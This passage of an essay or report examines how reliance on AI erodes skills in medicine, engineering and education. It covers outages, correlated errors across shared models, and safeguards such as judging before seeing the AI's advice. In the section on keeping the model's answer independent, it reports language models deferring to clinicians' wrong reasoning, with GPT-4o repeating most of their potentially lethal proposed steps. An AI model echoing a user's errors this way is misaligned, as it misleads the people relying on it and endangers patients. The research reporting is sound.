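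Later work suggests that the harm extends beyond one school. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) reports trials with 1,222 people on tasks such as mathematics and reading comprehension. People did better with AI, then did worse and gave up more often without it. The harm was concentrated among those who had asked for solutions rather than hints, though again they had chosen what to ask for.

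Ordinary study habits have changed too. Cosyn and Kurd-Misto (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, used records from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform owned by their employer, McGraw Hill. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent on word problems, which a chatbot can easily solve, fell by 26.9%. Cosyn and Kurd-Misto conclude that the students learned less, rather than simply studying more efficiently.

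### Medical trainees

Simar Bajaj, a medical student at Stanford, and Joseph Sakran, a trauma surgeon at Johns Hopkins, argued in the *Guardian* in August 2026 that the same thing may be happening to doctors. 凤凰网's Chinese-language account, *专家警示医学生过度依赖AI* (2026), relays their main example. When a supervisor asked for the possible diagnoses, a trainee used to struggle, offer an incomplete list, and learn, sometimes with embarrassment, from what she had left out. Now she can ask OpenEvidence and get a nearly perfect list, including diagnoses she would never have considered.

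Bajaj and Sakran also write that a doctor who has forgotten how to reason may relearn how, but one who never learned may be unable to learn later. That may be too strong, since people do learn difficult skills late in their careers. A more practical obstacle is that when residency ends, a doctor loses most of the supervisors whose job was to correct her.

In the usage data, however, fewer than one in seven of physicians' questions to OpenEvidence concerned diagnosis, while a third concerned treatment and management. If residents ask the same sorts of questions, they may be less at risk of never learning to diagnose than of never learning to choose and adjust a treatment, which the woman with the clot needs them to do.

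Medical training has not kept up with trainees' use of AI. Tsim and colleagues cite a survey in which 85.5% of medical trainees already used AI tools and 97.1% had received no formal instruction in AI. In *Artificial intelligence in residency education and family medicine*, Patri (2026) recalls a resident who brought her an answer from ChatGPT and asked whether it was right. The question was sensible, but a physician working alone at night has to answer it herself.

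There are few measured results. Tsim and colleagues describe an experiment in which medical students who saw misleading AI explanations made less accurate diagnoses than students who saw no explanation, and their confidence no longer reflected whether they were right. Medical educators call it mis-skilling if such students go on to reason in the same faulty way unaided. OnlineMedEd, a medical education company, defines the term as quietly adopting a tool's errors as one's own reasoning. But the experiment measured only the immediate effect of bad advice and did not follow the students to see whether the faulty reasoning lasted.

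*Large language models in emergency medicine education* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 53 studies and found too few comparable educational outcomes to combine the results. Nobody appears to have followed two groups of residents through training, one with a chatbot and one without, and then tested both unaided.

The Norwegian colonoscopy study comes closest to testing whether training with AI stops skills from forming. Its inexperienced endoscopists did no worse after using AI, but this is only slightly reassuring because beginners should improve with practice. They may have needed more time, or the software may have held them back. The study cannot show which, because it had no comparison group of beginners who worked without the software throughout.

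### Engineers who do not see what becomes of their designs

In *AI Use in Structural Engineering Practice, and the Preservation of Engineering Judgment* (2026), David Prevatt, a professor of civil engineering at the University of Florida, worries about a different part of learning. He argues that engineers acquire judgement by staying with a project from the first design through construction and use, and by being responsible for the result. In his view, they learn most when conditions on site differ from what they assumed.

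Firms increasingly divide engineering work into separate tasks, such as calculating loads or checking connections, and give them to different people, outside contractors or software. A young engineer may check a hundred connections and never see one of them built. The firm still has its drawings and calculations, so its work looks adequate, while its people understand less and less. Prevatt thinks this loss of understanding would be hard to see in any single project. He thinks it began before AI, as decades of codes, software and concern about liability turned much of the job into procedures, which are easy to automate.

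When a chatbot answers first, the trainee loses the chance to try the problem herself. When work is divided, the young engineer still gets to try, but she never finds out whether her assumption about a brace was true, so she can't learn from the result. This lack of feedback may be harder to fix. A supervisor can make a resident write her own list of diagnoses tomorrow, but an engineer may have to wait years to see how her roof behaves.

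Prevatt argues from experience and does not measure engineers' judgement. His main example also fits his argument poorly. After a tornado struck Lubbock, Texas, in 1970, researchers worked out how to make houses more resistant to tornadoes, yet builders in tornado-prone areas still put up vulnerable houses. This shows that builders and the people who write building codes ignored what researchers knew, which is a different failure from engineers never learning it. Seeing the consequences is also not always enough, since the engineers at Hartford knew that their roof was sagging and explained it away.

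Automation could help if firms used the hours it saves to send young engineers to building sites. But Prevatt worries that firms reward speed and correct procedure, and he gives no reason to think they would use the time that way.

### When people do learn from machines

The clearest evidence that AI does not generally harm learning comes from Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Half could use ChatGPT or any other AI tool. On an unaided test immediately afterwards, students allowed AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead, and they wrote better essays unaided.

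Students used AI most often to explain concepts, and those who did so kept an advantage. The 9% of users who had AI write for them handed in better essays on the day, but the benefit was gone a week later. Anthropic's engineers showed the same pattern, and this evidence has the same weakness because the students also chose how to use the tool.

AI helped these students on average and hurt the engineers, perhaps partly because the researchers gave the two groups different goals. Contractor and Reyes told students that their main task was to learn, while Shen and Tamkin told engineers to finish quickly. The tests also differed. Remembering how gene editing works is closer to knowing facts than to having a skill. A clear explanation is a good way to learn facts, but finding an error in a program or a treatment plan takes practice.

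People can also learn skills from AI, at least in some jobs. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied customer-support agents who worked with an AI that suggested replies. The tool raised the number of problems they resolved by about 15%, and when it went down, agents who had been using it kept some of their gains. Agents decide whether to send each suggestion and see within a minute how the customer responds, so they get feedback many times a day, even on replies they didn't write.

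Professional Go players have also improved since programs overtook them in 2016. Players can study a program's moves at home, but they have to play tournament games without it. Those games quickly show them whether they understood the moves, a regular test that physicians don't have.

AI tutors are designed to make the learner do the work. KQED describes one for a Harvard physics course that was instructed to reveal one step at a time and encourage students to try a problem before seeing the answer. In a randomised trial, students learned more from it than from a well-taught class. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a trial in British schools in which an AI tutor corrected misconceptions as well as human tutors did, and its students did better on the next topics. Both trials measured learning over a short period.

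Learners do not always need to try a task before getting help from AI, though. Midwest Frontier AI describes a trial with about 100 law students at the University of Minnesota, in which some had AI from the start and others had it only to edit their finished work. The American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* reports that the early users did better later, even after the researchers took AI away. AI had helped them draw together the legal materials, so they may have begun the later work with a better grasp of the law. The trial had no group that never used AI, so it is stronger evidence that the timing of help matters than that AI beats working alone.

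People who are already skilled also seem to learn more from practice with AI than trainees do. Contractor and Reyes cite a study of patent lawyers in which practice with an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior lawyers but not of junior ones. A senior lawyer can compare the machine's draft with the one she would have written and learn from the difference. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 competitive programmers and found that stronger signs of AI use in their practice went with slower improvement among ordinary users, but not among those linked to elite teams, who must compete without AI. Talent and motivation could explain much of that difference. In another study, however, adults with less education kept some of their gains after losing the tool.

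Most of these conditions work against a resident on a busy ward. She has a patient waiting, getting a dose is more urgent than learning how to choose one, and she may never hear how the treatment turned out. But she can still change what she asks the tool. If she asks what dose to give, she gets a plan to sign. If she first writes down a dose and then asks what could make the kidney estimate wrong in this patient, she has attempted the problem herself, and the answer may prompt her to check the patient's arms for muscle loss.

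## How shared dependence makes a whole sector fragile

A hospital whose residents never learn to choose a dose without software can get help from a neighbouring hospital when the software fails, but only if the neighbour has people who can still do the task or software that is still running. When a whole sector relies on the same few tools, its members can all lose their fallback at the same time, all make the same error, and then wait years for new experts.

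Much of the case that shared dependence makes a sector fragile rests on arithmetic and on evidence from other fields. In *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration*, Ahmed, Anni and Rony (2026) describe how lost skill deepens dependence on AI and how one failure can set off others, but they acknowledge that these links are largely untested.

### When the tool stops

Suppose the clinics in a region treat 10,000 patients a year with an AI tool that is down 1% of the time. Assisted plans succeed 98% of the time. Clinicians working alone used to succeed 95% of the time, but after years of relying on the tool they succeed only 90% of the time. If d is the share of time the tool is down,

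average success = (1 − d) × assisted success + d × unassisted success

This gives a success rate of 97.97% before the loss of skill and 97.92% after it, so the clinics have 208 failures a year instead of 203. But among the 100 patients they treat during outages, failures double from 5 to 10.

A hospital that watches only its overall results will almost certainly miss this loss of skill. To have an 80% chance of detecting such a small drop in the overall success rate at the usual level of statistical significance, it would need about 1.26 million cases from before the drop and as many from after it. If it measured unassisted performance directly, about 430 cases from each period would be enough. An improvement in the tool can also hide the loss. If assisted success rises from 98% to 98.1%, the overall rate rises to 98.02%, even though the clinicians have become worse at working alone.

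The same numbers are also a good argument for using the tool. Without it, clinicians who had kept their skills would have 500 failures a year. Even with the weakened clinicians, the tool would have to be down 37.5% of the time before the clinics had that many failures. But the average doesn't show that failures during an outage happen close together. One percent of a year is about three and a half days. If those days come in one stretch, every clinic in the region performs worst at the same time, and none can take another's difficult patients.

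Downtime of 1% is realistic for an AI service. Uptime Institute (2026) notes that Claude's API, which other companies' software uses to access Anthropic's models, was available about 99.05% of the time in the 90 days to late April 2026. That amounts to roughly 20 hours of disruption. Notebookcheck puts downtime in the 90 days to early September at about eight hours (0.4%) for ChatGPT and 13 hours (0.6%) for Claude.

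### Outages in 2025 and 2026

Disruptions to AI services have become more frequent as use has grown. ICT Business' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* reports figures from Ookla, an internet-measurement company that counted the days when users reported more than ten times as many problems with a service as on its median day. Four major AI apps together had six such days in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Claude accounted for 39 of the 51, but it had almost no reports in early 2025, so part of its increase may reflect a larger number of users.

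On 3 September 2026, Claude, Grok and ChatGPT all failed within a few hours of one another. Outages are common, but Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, called it unusual for all three to go down at once. According to the timeline in Tauschek's *Overlapping AI Outages Expose an Enterprise Resilience Gap*, Claude's main incident lasted almost three hours and Grok's about three and a half. Both were failing throughout the 34 minutes when ChatGPT's errors were worst.

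Nobody has confirmed a common cause. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports that OpenAI blamed a routing error and Anthropic an infrastructure issue. Grok's developer, SpaceXAI, confirmed an outage at its Memphis computing centre that also affected unnamed "compute partners". Tauschek suggests that the failures may have been unrelated, or that people and programs switching away from one failed service may have overloaded the next. Either way, a clinic that kept a second AI subscription as a backup could have lost both services.

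The Google Cloud outage of June 2025 is a clearer case of common-mode failure. Google copied a faulty settings update around the world within seconds, and many of its cloud services returned errors for about three hours. Several services at Cloudflare, a separate company, then failed because they stored data with a supplier that the Google outage had knocked out. A customer who had bought from both companies for safety still depended on one component. In October 2025, a fault at Amazon's cloud business lasted more than 14 hours and disrupted many services, including ChatGPT.

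These incident records measure errors in the service but not the effects on people's work. For a diary study, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, asked ten heavy users in South Korea, most of them students, to work for four days without language models. Participants put tasks off, dropped some, and accepted lower quality in others. Some were reluctant to ask other people for help because they had got used to asking a chatbot and feared being a burden. A clinic that needs its staff to consult one another during an outage could have the same problem.

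Oh and colleagues interpret these gaps as signs that people had reorganised their work around the tool rather than lost skill. The study could not distinguish between the two because nobody had tested the participants before they started using AI. One participant said she had never done a coding task without ChatGPT and doubted that she could, which sounds more like never-skilling.

Evidence from Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in spring 2023 is more reassuring. *Beyond Code* (2025) describes research that found no significant overall change in the quantity or quality of Italian software developers' output, although they resolved notably fewer reported issues. Less experienced developers did better without ChatGPT. But ChatGPT was only a few months old at the time, so developers had little time to lose skills or build their work around it.

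Hospitals have had much longer to become dependent on computers. In May 2024 a ransomware attack on Ascension, which ran about 140 US hospitals, forced staff to write records and orders on paper for weeks. That July, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Mass General Brigham cancelled its non-urgent appointments for the day.

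Both incidents show dependence on computers in general. A physician who cannot open the records does not know her patient's allergies or last creatinine level, however skilled she is. To show that staff had lost skill, someone would have to give them the information they needed and compare their decisions with those they made before they had the software. The accountants who had already forgotten routine tasks by the time their employer withdrew their software are better evidence of lost skill than any of these outages.

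### When many users make the same error

A tool can also do damage while running normally. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that applications in healthcare, finance, education and other fields now rely on a small number of models, so a fault in one model can affect every application built on it.

Suppose 100 hospitals each use a different model, and each model has an independent 1% chance per year of developing a serious error. Now suppose they all use one model with the same 1% chance.

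| | 100 separate models | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of hospitals affected per year | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that no hospital is affected in a year | 37% | 99% |
| Chance that ten or more are affected in a year | about 1 in 13 million | 1 in 100 |

A patient in any one hospital faces the same risk whether the 100 hospitals use separate models or share one. But if the models are separate and one hospital's model produces wrong plans, the other 99 hospitals are probably fine, and doctors at the affected hospital may notice that its plans differ from those elsewhere. If all 100 hospitals share the faulty model, they get the same wrong plans, and the agreement between them makes the plans look correct.

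The shared model will also usually have the better safety record. Over ten years, a regulator has a 90% chance of seeing no failures with the shared model, but should expect about ten with separate models.

Splitting the hospitals among five independent models limits the damage from any one model's error to 20 hospitals. It also raises the chance that ten or more hospitals are affected in a year to 4.9%, because any of the five models could go wrong. The sector then faces smaller, more frequent failures instead of a rare disaster, which is better if the unaffected hospitals can help the others.

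In *When ChatGPT Stops Talking*, the financial economist Xiaoxue He (2026) studied 21 ChatGPT outages during US trading hours in 2023 and 2024 and found signs of this kind of synchronisation among amateur investors. These investors' trading volume fell by 5.6% during outages, which suggests that some of them were using ChatGPT to trade. Share prices also moved together less. A single common factor explained 11.4% of price movements across the market during outages, against 17.0% at comparable times on other days. Xiaoxue He argues that investors' mistakes usually cancel out in part, but that ChatGPT pushes them in the same direction. The evidence is indirect because the data do not show which investors used ChatGPT.

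People share a tool's errors only if they adopt its answers, and skilled people may not. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) examined 179 questions that were open on the forecasting site Metaculus when ChatGPT appeared. After accounting for how forecasts improve as evidence arrives, it found no significant shift towards language models' answers, though the test was too weak to rule out a small effect. These forecasters were also much more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to defer to them, whereas a physician asking a model about another specialty often has good reason to do so.

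### Whether a second model is an independent check

Hospitals that use different models are safer only if the models make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 language models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

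*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) reports a similar pattern in simulated financial markets, where two highly capable models from different companies were more correlated than two weak ones from the same company. If this holds in medicine, hospitals will see fewer errors as models improve, but a second model will be less likely to catch the ones that remain.

A simple formula converts such correlations into a number of independent opinions. If M models have errors with an average correlation of ρ, they are worth

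M_eff = M / (1 + (M − 1)ρ)

independent models. With no correlation, four models count as four, and with perfect correlation they count as one. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Different Models, Shared Failures*, applied this to models that outline organs and tumours in medical images. Groups of four different models were worth between 1.56 and 2.92 independent ones, depending on the task.

Spiro found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. By the same formula, the three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. Human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3, so three people would be equivalent to between 1.9 and 2.5 independent forecasters. The comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction.

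In the most direct medical test, Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, gave 32 difficult cases from real patients to seven AI systems, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. All seven failed 11 of the cases. If their failures had been independent and the cases equally hard, they would have had about six failures in common. On nine of the 11 multiple-choice cases, most of the systems chose the same wrong answer.

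Identical errors are especially dangerous. On one hip X-ray, all seven systems missed the same second fracture, so a physician who consulted two of them would have felt reassured. All seven also failed the case of a 73-year-old woman with a painful knee replacement, but they disagreed about which bone was broken, which might have prompted a physician to look again. Sharma and colleagues chose hard cases, so the failure rates are a poor guide to everyday use. No physicians attempted the same cases for comparison.

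*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) challenges the usual way of measuring shared error. If two models both get easy questions right and hard ones wrong, they will agree more often than their overall accuracy predicts, even if they are unrelated. When Jo and colleagues allowed for the difficulty of each question, most of the excess agreement in two large datasets disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative. But they had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers. If all the models share a blind spot, the questions it affects will look hard, and the method will not detect the shared error.

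If two models fail on the same patients, the second is a poor check on the first, whether the cause is similar training or a hard case. For a hospital choosing a fallback, whether physicians also fail on those patients matters more than why the models do. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) points out that models learn largely from text written by people and may absorb the habits of thought that mislead clinicians, so hospitals need to test models and physicians on the same cases. The doctors in the Spanish simulated consultations were an imperfect check, but they usually avoided the AI's wrong diagnosis when they could not see it.

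### Why recovery takes years

During a three-hour outage, all that matters is what people can do that day. The time it takes to train new experts matters if a tool is gone for months, perhaps because its developer has closed or someone has found a serious fault that nobody can fix quickly.

Professionals who are out of practice may regain their skills fairly quickly, which would fit the Norwegian colonoscopy results. People who never learned the skills need full training from experts.

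Suppose a specialty needs 1,000 people who can work without the tool, training takes five years, and each expert can train one person at a time. If 500 experts remain, the specialty can recover in five years. If only 100 remain, there will be 200 after five years, 400 after ten, 800 after fifteen, and enough only after twenty. Recovery takes about four times as long after losing nine-tenths of the experts as after losing half, because fewer are left to teach. Retirements, which this example ignores, would make recovery slower.

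The engineers who replaced the Sleipner platform did not have this problem, because enough of them still knew the slide-rule methods. A generation later, engineers might have needed a training programme before they could use those methods.

### Why each firm's choice makes sense

A clinic that considers only its own patients' results may be acting reasonably when it lets its skills fade. Suppose clinicians at the clinics with 10,000 patients could keep their skills by treating some patients without the tool, and that this would prevent five failures a year during outages. Unassisted work fails 5% of the time and assisted work 2%, so treating 100 patients without the tool would cause three extra failures. Treating more than about 167 patients a year this way would therefore cause more failures than it prevented.

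Her calculation leaves out the benefit to other hospitals. Clinicians who can work without the tool could also help a neighbouring hospital whose tool has failed, train its residents, or notice an error that affects everyone who uses the same model. Her clinic would pay the whole cost of keeping them in practice and receive only part of the benefit. She may also assume that she can borrow such clinicians from elsewhere. She can while most hospitals still have them, but if every manager makes the same assumption, no hospital will have any to lend.

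Competition adds to the pressure. ACEC Research Institute's *Leading Through AI Risk* (2026) draws on interviews with 21 people from engineering firms and the organisations around them. Many thought that failing to adapt to AI might be a greater long-term risk than adopting it too quickly, though the report also warns that AI is changing how engineers develop judgement. Some of those interviewed sell AI software or advice and may have an interest in saying this, but a firm that keeps slower methods while its rivals cut their prices does have a problem. One participant in the diary study, an engineering student, said he used to think using language models was cheating and now thought that anyone who didn't use them was "the only one losing out".

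The choice of model poses a similar problem. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises a 2021 result by Kleinberg and Raghavan, who proved that a shared scoring system can look best to each organisation and still leave society worse off than less precise but independent judgements would. It also cites research showing that many tasks have several equally accurate models that disagree about individual cases. Hospitals could therefore sometimes use different models without losing average accuracy. But a hospital that picks a less popular model gives up the convenience of using one its neighbours and new staff already know, while most of the benefit of variety goes to others.

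### Correcting every copy at once

The best argument for a shared system is that its developer can correct it everywhere at once. Suppose each hospital has a 2% chance per month of noticing that its model is wrong. A hospital with its own model will take 50 months on average to notice. If 100 hospitals share a model and the first to notice tells the developer, the chance that at least one notices in a given month is 87%, and the average wait is just over a month.

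In the earlier example, when each hospital has its own model, about one hospital's model a year goes wrong, and that hospital then uses it for 50 months. The shared model goes wrong once a century on average, and 100 hospitals then use it for 1.15 months each. Separate models therefore lead to about 50 hospital-months of faulty plans per year, compared with about 1.2 for the shared model. Hospitals that share a model can also find errors that are too rare to notice in one hospital's records but clear in the combined records of 100.

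This is a large advantage, but it depends on people noticing errors independently and on the developer acting quickly. If skill loss cut each hospital's monthly chance of noticing an error from 2% to 0.02%, the error would go unnoticed for more than four years on average, and all 100 hospitals would use the faulty model throughout. Hospitals with separate models would take even longer to find their errors, but they would not all be wrong at the same time.

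Corrections do not always reach everyone, either. Many organisations were still using Epic's old sepsis model three years after the improved one came out. Automatic updates would solve that problem, but they can spread a fault just as fast. Tauschek reports that in November 2025, Cloudflare's systems sent an oversized file across its whole network. The traffic-handling software failed, and the main disruption lasted just over three hours.

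## Ways to keep skills and independent checks alive

A developer can correct a shared model everywhere at once, but only if somebody notices that it is wrong. Noticing requires people who form their own judgements and are skilled enough to judge well. A hospital can try to keep its staff skilled and independent by changing how they make each decision, how they practise, how much it lets the tool do, and what it measures. Most of the evidence concerns single decisions, because researchers can test a change to one in an afternoon. There is much less evidence on how to preserve skills, which fade over years.

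### Judging before seeing the plan

The most obvious safeguard is for the physician to write down the dose she would prescribe before she opens the tool's plan. If the doses differ, she has to work out which is wrong.

*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) compared consulting an AI before and after forming one's own answer, in a test with 70 US physicians and a customised version of GPT-4. Physicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85% on difficult diagnostic cases. Those who answered first scored 75% using ordinary reference sources, then 82% after consulting the AI. The difference between 85% and 82% could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the physicians who saw the AI first did significantly better, by 8.9 percentage points.

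The trial was a poor test of what judging first is meant to do, because nobody planted errors in the advice and the AI alone scored 87% (90% in the paper's summary). When advice is that good, anything that makes physicians less willing to accept it will tend to lower their scores.

In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), nineteen veterinary radiologists checked 40 X-rays of dogs, each for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's answers from the start, and eight saw them only after recording their own. On findings that experts usually agree about, those who recorded their own answers first were right 66% of the time when the AI was wrong, compared with 62% for the others. When the AI was right, the figures were 94% and 96%.

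With so few radiologists, these gaps may be chance. Taken at face value, judging first gains 4 points on the AI's errors and loses 2 on its correct answers. If e is the AI's error rate, it raises overall accuracy only if

4e > 2(1 − e)

which means the AI must be wrong more than a third of the time. This AI was wrong on 6% of all findings.

Radiologists who had recorded an answer hardly ever changed it. They revised 70 of 10,560 findings, or about 5% of those on which they and the AI disagreed. Participants in an experiment on planning meals for people with diabetes gave up their answers far more easily. In *Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025), 108 people answered each question alone before they saw an AI's suggestion. When the AI was wrong, participants who had started with the right answer abandoned it in 94 of 203 cases. Recording an answer may therefore protect experts, who are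 used to defending their opinions, much better than it protects beginners.

Judging first also fails if the physician makes the same mistake as the machine. If she overlooks the missing muscle and writes down the standard dose for the woman with the blood clot, the tool's identical plan will seem to confirm her choice.

The better reasons for judging first are practice and measurement. A physician who writes down a dose before seeing the tool's answer has done the task herself, and the patient still benefits from the tool. The hospital also gets a record of what she would have done unaided, which is how Everett and colleagues obtained their 75%. Both experiments were too short to show whether the habit preserves skill. Judging first seems to add little time. The veterinary radiologists took no longer, and the physicians took about a minute longer per case, or a minute and a half once the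 researchers excluded six people who had not followed the instructions.

### Keeping the model's answer independent

A physician who records her judgement and then pastes it into a chatbot may not get an independent second opinion. Everett and colleagues instructed their AI to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's answers, but the transcripts suggested that it had not.

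In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, several of the same researchers (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) gave 21 configurations of eight language models 61 published cases, with and without a clinician's reasoning. When the clinician's list of diagnoses left out the right one, the models were on average 5.4 percentage points less likely to include it. The drop was 29.8 points for GPT-4o and zero for the best configuration of Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-4o also repeated 78% of the clinician's proposed next steps that expert raters thought could kill the patient.

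Keeping the clinician's view from the model also has a drawback. A good list from the clinician made all 21 configurations more likely to include the right diagnosis, by 20.4 points on average, although some of that gain was simple copying. A hospital could get both benefits by having the software produce and store its own answer from the case alone, show it only after the physician has recorded hers, and then let her discuss the case with it. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* suggests something similar, but only as a hypothesis. Lopez and colleagues tested a simpler measure, telling the model that the clinician was unsure. This restored the accuracy that three leading models had lost to misleading reasoning and kept the benefit of good reasoning.

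### Designs that force deliberation

Having users make their own judgment before they see the machine's answer is one of several cognitive forcing functions, features that interrupt automatic acceptance of advice. Others make users wait for the answer or ask for it.

In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), 199 people recruited online looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI advised them and was right 75% of the time. When it was wrong, people who saw its advice with an ordinary explanation picked the right ingredient 8% of the time, compared with 27% for people given a forcing function (a design meant to make them think before accepting the advice) and 49% for people with no AI. The forcing function therefore recovered a little less than half of the accuracy lost when the AI was wrong.

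Forcing did not improve results overall. People scored 57% across all questions with it and 56% without it, which implies that they did about 5 points worse with forcing when the AI was right. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) makes the same point about this experiment, that forcing functions reduce reliance on correct as well as incorrect advice. In the override formula, they raise both h and f. They are worth having where the machine's errors do much more harm than a wrong override, and probably not elsewhere.

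The forcing designs that reduced over-reliance most were often the ones users found frustrating or cumbersome, according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026). A physician who meets the same obstacle forty times a day will look for a way around it. Forcing can fail even when people comply. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 participants in which three forcing designs did not reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced into psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence. The designs did worst among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

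Displaying the AI's confidence requires less effort from the user. Chen and colleagues tried six designs with 18 people each, and accuracy rose significantly when people could see the AI's confidence beside their own. Questions from the AI that prompted people to reflect did not help significantly. But participants had already answered each question twice before they saw the design, so some of the gain may come from reconsidering the question. Displaying confidence also helps only if the number is lower when the answer is wrong, which has mostly not been true of the confidence language models state.

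### A warning light made from three other models

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial from Lahore that combined a general warning with a specific one. Some of the researchers had previously shown that AI-trained physicians follow planted errors. In this trial, 72 AI-trained physicians received six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the six recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors.

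Physicians in the experiment's treatment group were told how well ChatGPT did on benchmarks, so that they would not expect perfection. They also saw a traffic light beside each recommendation, with a numerical rating of its accuracy averaged from three language models of different families. Physicians in the control group saw only the recommendations.

The physicians with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the whole gain came from the three cases with planted errors, the difference on those cases was about 15 points. This is the best evidence that a simple change to the screen can protect physicians from wrong advice, although the interval includes a very small benefit. The physicians received both cues together, so it is unclear which one worked.

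Three other language models set the traffic light, and they are most likely to catch planted errors like the ones in this test. The researchers wrote the errors into ChatGPT's answers, so there was no particular reason for the other models to make the same ones. When language models make errors on their own, they often give the same wrong answer, as the comparison of 71 models showed. The three models might therefore approve an error that ChatGPT had made itself, and a green light would then make the physician less likely to look again. A fairer test would use ChatGPT's own mistakes.

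The light also does nothing to maintain physicians' skills. A physician who learns to check carefully when it is red and sign when it is green now relies on machines to decide when to think, too.

### Practice without the tool

Aviation has the longest experience of asking people to work without automation they normally use. In January 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration sent airlines a safety alert on manual flight operations (SAFO 13002) because flight data showed an increase in manual handling errors. The agency encouraged airlines to give pilots opportunities to fly by hand in training and on ordinary flights, and suggested doing so when workload was low. It also asked airlines to make clear when pilots should use the automation instead.

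The alert was advisory and did not specify a number of hours. US rules do require airline pilots to have made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days, which they may do in a simulator. But this requirement does not test the skills that faded most in the 747 simulator study, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display. A pilot can fly by hand every week with the map switched on and never practise that skill. A physician who examines patients all day does not practise choosing a dose if software always chooses it. Practice without AI has to include the mental tasks that software normally performs.

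Nobody knows how much practice is enough. Park and colleagues report that, in their simulation, making people do 20% of their tasks without AI preserved 92% more skill than the baseline. That figure is an increase over the baseline, not the share of skill people kept. If the baseline was 0.16, the average skill in the simulations at an AI capability of 0.90, then 92% more is only 0.31. They also report that periodic AI failures raised skill 2.7-fold, since the simulated people had to practise when the AI was down.

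Their equation can be turned around to ask how much unaided work a person needs. Let u be the share of her work that she does herself, r the forgetting rate divided by the learning rate, and H the level of skill she wants to keep. Ignoring the small constant ε as before, the resting-level formula becomes

u = r / (r + 1 − H)

To keep a skill of 0.8, she must do 9% of her work unaided if r is 0.02, the value implied by Park and colleagues' estimate for endoscopists, and 75% if r is 0.6, the value in their simulations. A hospital setting a schedule for unaided work would need to measure r for its own staff and tasks, and r would probably differ between reading a scan and choosing a drug.

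Simulation lets people practise without risk to patients, and it can include far more wrong plans than a good tool produces in ordinary use. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* recommends training clinicians with deliberately wrong AI advice. It also recommends that they first assess the patient without AI, and pause whenever the AI's output conflicts with what they see at the bedside. These recommendations are sensible, but the trial of already trained physicians in Pakistan shows that knowing about AI errors is not enough to catch them. Simulation also takes staff time, and people behave differently when they know that some of the plans are wrong.

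### Withholding a helpful tool from a patient

In the MASAI trial, screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women than screening without it. If AI helped a service that screens 100,000 women a year by the same amount, having radiologists read a tenth of the mammograms without AI would mean finding about 14 fewer cancers a year. Some of those cancers would never have harmed anyone, and doctors would find others later, but a few women would probably be worse off.

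The argument for treating some patients without the tool, despite the risk, is that other patients depend on the skill. In the earlier example of the region's clinics, treating 100 patients without the tool caused three extra failures and could prevent five during outages. Hospitals already accept a similar tradeoff when they let trainees operate, because otherwise there would be no surgeons in twenty years.

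However, the three patients who are harmed are not the five who benefit, and they went to the clinic to be treated, not to keep the staff in practice. Trainees are also an imperfect comparison, because a supervisor is there to take over, whereas an experienced radiologist reading without AI may have nobody to catch what she misses.

A hospital can avoid much of the conflict by delaying the tool instead of withholding it. The physician chooses a dose before seeing the tool's plan, then sees the plan before she signs the order. The radiologist reads the mammogram alone, and the software then shows any marks she missed. The patient loses only some of the time the software would have saved. Delaying the tool is harder in a colonoscopy because the software works while the camera moves. A second pass through the bowel would take extra minutes and might cause discomfort.

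Delay is still imperfect practice, because someone who knows that the software will check her work may search less carefully. This is one explanation for the fall in detection in the Polish colonoscopy study. Some practice probably has to happen without a later software check. A hospital could do this in tasks where the tool has shown no benefit for its staff, as with the experienced Norwegian endoscopists, so that patients lose little or nothing. It could also choose cases in which a mistake is easy to reverse. Easy cases give little practice for hard ones, so simulation would still have to cover the dangerous part of the job.

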